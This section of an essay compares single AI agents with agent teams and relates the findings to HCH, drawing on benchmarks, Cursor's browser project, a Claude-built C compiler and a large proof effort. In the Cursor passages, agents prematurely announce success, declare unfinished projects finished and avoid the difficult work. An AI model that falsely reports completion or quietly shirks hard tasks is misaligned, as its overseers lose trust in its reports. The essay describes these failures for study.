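*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs a program simply joined together, an orchestrator with subagents, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. Each team member got fewer steps, so that the team's total matched the single agent's.

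The table shows the single agent's average score and the percentage by which two kinds of team raised or lowered it. For example, the orchestrator raised the score in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative increase of 80.8 per cent.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
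| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Debating teams did somewhat better than the orchestrator in web research (+9.2 per cent) and office tasks (+5.6 per cent). The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, but individual results varied very widely.

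The reasons for the two extremes are visible in the records of the agents' work. To analyse a company, one subagent can read the news about regulation, another the official filings and a third the reports on operations. A single agent has to read these one after another and tends to cover each too thinly. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used tokens that the agents needed for thinking.

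Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. But the study used only six sets of tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from that of the task's structure. In Minecraft crafting, for instance, a single agent scored above the threshold, but the steps also had to happen in a fixed order. The two sets of programming and command-line tasks used only 20 examples for each combination, so the smaller differences there mean little.

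For HCH, the important questions are the ones a single copy would usually get wrong, so its accuracy on them is below the threshold. That leaves room for improvement, but the questions may still not be divisible. Single-agent accuracy on the command-line tasks was also below the threshold, and adding an orchestrator made the results worse.

### How errors grow

For the study's best-known figures, which concern errors, Kim and colleagues estimated from the records how much extra work coordination failures caused. Compared with a single agent, the factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating equals, 5.1 for the mixed arrangement and 4.4 under an orchestrator. They attribute the difference to checking, since an orchestrator can compare its subagents' reports before combining them.

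These factors are not failure rates. When Kim and colleagues compared how often teams and single agents failed a task, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, single agents failed 53 per cent of the time, independent agents 63 per cent and orchestrated teams 54 per cent. The larger factors also didn't help predict success once the statistical model accounted for other measures.

An orchestrator reduced one kind of mistake that matters for HCH, which is failing to use a fact that was established earlier. The rate of such omissions was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for single agents, 24.1 per cent for independent agents and 8.3 per cent under an orchestrator. A parent who reads several reports side by side could similarly notice that one ignores another. This wouldn't help with the four-lane road in Eastfield, which no report mentioned.

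### Who designs the division?

The financial tasks could be divided in a fairly obvious way. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined six systems that automatically design a team for each task or type of task. They compared these teams with one model that answered five times and took a majority vote. The vote was usually at least as accurate and often cost less than a tenth as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics, where teams using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained significantly.

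The other tasks may not have suited teams, so Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 problems that did. In each problem, several investors' trades are hidden in tables of share prices, and the task is to find which investor could reach a certain profit first. An agent can work out each investor's date separately. The automatically designed teams still lost to the vote. A team designed by experts had the best combination of accuracy and cost with every model they compared except the oldest, GPT-4o. In that team, one agent set out the structure of the problem, and an ordinary program assigned the investors to pairs of agents and compared the final dates.

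So there was a good way to divide the work, but the systems built to find one didn't. This fits Wentworth's view that finding the division is the hard part. The automatic designs often gave several agents the same work under different role names, a problem also common in offices.

Even when a task is divided well, someone has to decide what to tell each worker. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on this skill in 110 invented situations that mixed relevant information with distractions. GPT-5.5 was far ahead of the others, while Opus 4.8 was notably weak despite being good at programming. Being good at a job evidently doesn't make a model good at briefing others to do it, and the same may be true of Hugh. *OrchBench* (2026) found in simulations that good orchestration depended less on the number of agents than on preserving information between tasks that rely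 on each other.

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that extra model calls help more on harder problems. It tested five open models on chess puzzles, programming problems and mathematics, with measures of how hard people find each item. The models revised an answer, chose the best of three or debated. The largest average gain over a carefully tuned single call was 4.6 percentage points, and it took two to four times the tokens of a plain call. None of these methods divides a problem into parts, so the result bears on HCH's use of repeated answers and critics more than on its use of subquestions.

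### One long memory or many short ones

Some developers avoid dividing work at all. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has argued for keeping a programming task in one agent. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost. If one agent draws the scenery for a simple game and another draws the bird that flies through it, the two may not match, whereas an agent that does both remembers what it has already drawn.

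A long memory also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains that every file an agent reads stays in its context, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run. The guide therefore suggests giving subagents side tasks, such as finding out how an existing program handles logins.

Both pieces of advice can be right, depending on the task. Finding out how a program handles logins may mean reading dozens of files, but the answer fits into a paragraph and the main agent knows how it will use it. Drawing half of a game involves hundreds of small choices that affect the other half. A parent in HCH should delegate tasks like the login search. It would ideally do tasks like the drawing alone, but it has only fifteen minutes.

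### A browser built by planners

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how agents at Cursor, which makes programming software, built a web browser. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing success too early. Lin then tried a flat arrangement, in which equal agents claimed tasks through one shared file. An agent had to lock the file while changing it, and agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents got through only as much work as one to three. Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but the agents were still confused.

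The agents also chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser. The lack of clear responsibility seems to have been enough to cause this. Office workers might do the same to avoid blame, but these agents had no reputation to protect.

Next, Lin put one agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code and combining the results. The agent began stopping at random, doing the work itself and declaring the project finished. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs. In the final design, a root planner divides the project among subplanners, which can divide their parts again, and workers carry out single tasks. A worker knows nothing about the larger system and communicates with no one until it finishes, when it sends its planner a report with the result, its concerns and any unexpected findings.

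This is very close to HCH, and closer to the strong version than the weak one, because planners last a long time and keep receiving reports. Lin also ran into bureaucratic problems. At first one agent checked and combined all the changes, but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, so he removed it. Requiring perfect code at every step also caused trouble, because many agents would rush to fix the same small error. Lin accepted a low, steady rate of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

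Some of the browser's faults came from the instructions given at the top of the hierarchy. An instruction to implement the official specifications led agents to work at length on features that few people use. Lin had taken for granted that the browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents neglected speed until he gave explicit instructions and enforced time limits. His wish for speed was like the house-buyer's wish for a walk to school, except that Lin could run the browser and notice that it was slow.

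At its peak, the system made about 1,000 changes to the code an hour, and it ran for a week without help. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying that the browser "kind of works". Lin didn't compare the hierarchy with a single agent on the same budget. He had rejected a single agent because it would take far too long, so the project is better evidence for the speed of hierarchies than for the quality of their work.

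### A compiler built without managers

Another large project succeeded with a flat arrangement that had no orchestrator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared store of code, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes. If two agents claimed the same task, the software managing the store made the second choose another.

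Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He wrote that they had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. The tests therefore divided the work as well as checking it, which is probably why this flat arrangement worked better than Cursor's.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux operating system. Compiling it was a single enormous test, so all 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of Linux's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler he could trust, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, so different agents could work on different files. As with the clicking dials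 in Simon's example, the agents could now check part of a solution before they had the whole.

After two weeks and nearly $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler. It could build Linux and passed 99 per cent of most test suites. But it still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran inefficiently. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. The compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. He concluded that design becomes more important as AI automates the writing of code (Willison 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*).

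### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's team of agents, the largest known, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. They proved that the equations of fluid motion allow a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

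OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) partly describes how OpenAI organised its agents. It divided them into groups and let them send messages within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents over from other prize problems and gave them that solution to build on. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received this guidance.

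The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

OpenAI's account doesn't specify whether some agents supervised others, how an agent decided whom to write to, or what the messages contained. The winning group could have been a deep hierarchy, a flat team or something in between. The project therefore shows that a very large team can solve an extremely hard problem, but not that a hierarchy can.

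According to the published totals, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, so most of what they wrote was probably their own work rather than conversation. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work. OpenAI didn't report what a smaller group could have done with the same number of tokens. About 100 agents solved the related problem, which suggests that team size was not the only thing that mattered.

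### Parts, checks and memory

These successes have three things in common. The work had parts that agents could do separately, such as reading different sources, fixing different bugs or trying different approaches to a proof. The agents or their developers usually had a check that was easy to run and that they could trust, such as a test suite, GCC or Lean. Agents could also use each other's results, through a shared store of code or Codex's collections of ideas. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, and developers are more likely to publish their successes, so this pattern is not an established rule. The compiler project comes closest to an experiment, because the same team stalled on Linux and recovered after Carlini gave it a better check.

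Adding agents may not help if there is no reliable way to check their results. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes agents that built machine-learning systems. When three agents worked in parallel, their best result improved, but they were so bad at identifying it that their final submission was about as good as without the extra agents. Suppose each of three independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding. At least one succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time, but someone who can't tell which attempts succeeded still picks a successful one only half the time.

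In 2022 Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about dividing up mathematics than anything that touches the real world. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this well. But compilers and company accounts belong to the real world too, so whether somebody can check the work may be a more useful distinction. The financial analysts are a partial exception, since the orchestrator had no answer key and had to compare its subagents' reports. Kim and colleagues think the structured figures in the reports made this comparison easier.

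HCH has some of these advantages when Hugh asks for a proof, but fewer when he asks for a judgement. If the house-buyer asks whether the family should move at all, copies can separately consider schools, money and friends. But how much each matters depends on the others. A better school may justify a higher mortgage only if the children would also keep their friends, so whoever weighs these factors has to consider them together.

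Shared memory is the easiest condition for designers to supply. Weak HCH has almost none, but the pointers in strong HCH can work much like a shared codebase. However, agents can rely on shared code partly because tests expose many of its faults. If a copy saves the mistaken conclusion that children would soon make new friends, other copies can build on it for a long time without seeing any sign of the error.

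A trustworthy check is the hardest of the three to provide. When copies judge whether to move, or whether an AI system's plan is acceptable, they can usually test the answer only by asking another copy's opinion. They can check some of the facts behind it, such as the size of a mortgage payment, but not how much weight they gave each one. The agent projects didn't have to solve this problem, because people made the judgements that no program could check. Carlini decided what the compiler had to do, Lin noticed that the browser project was neglecting speed, and OpenAI's researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved their agents to it.
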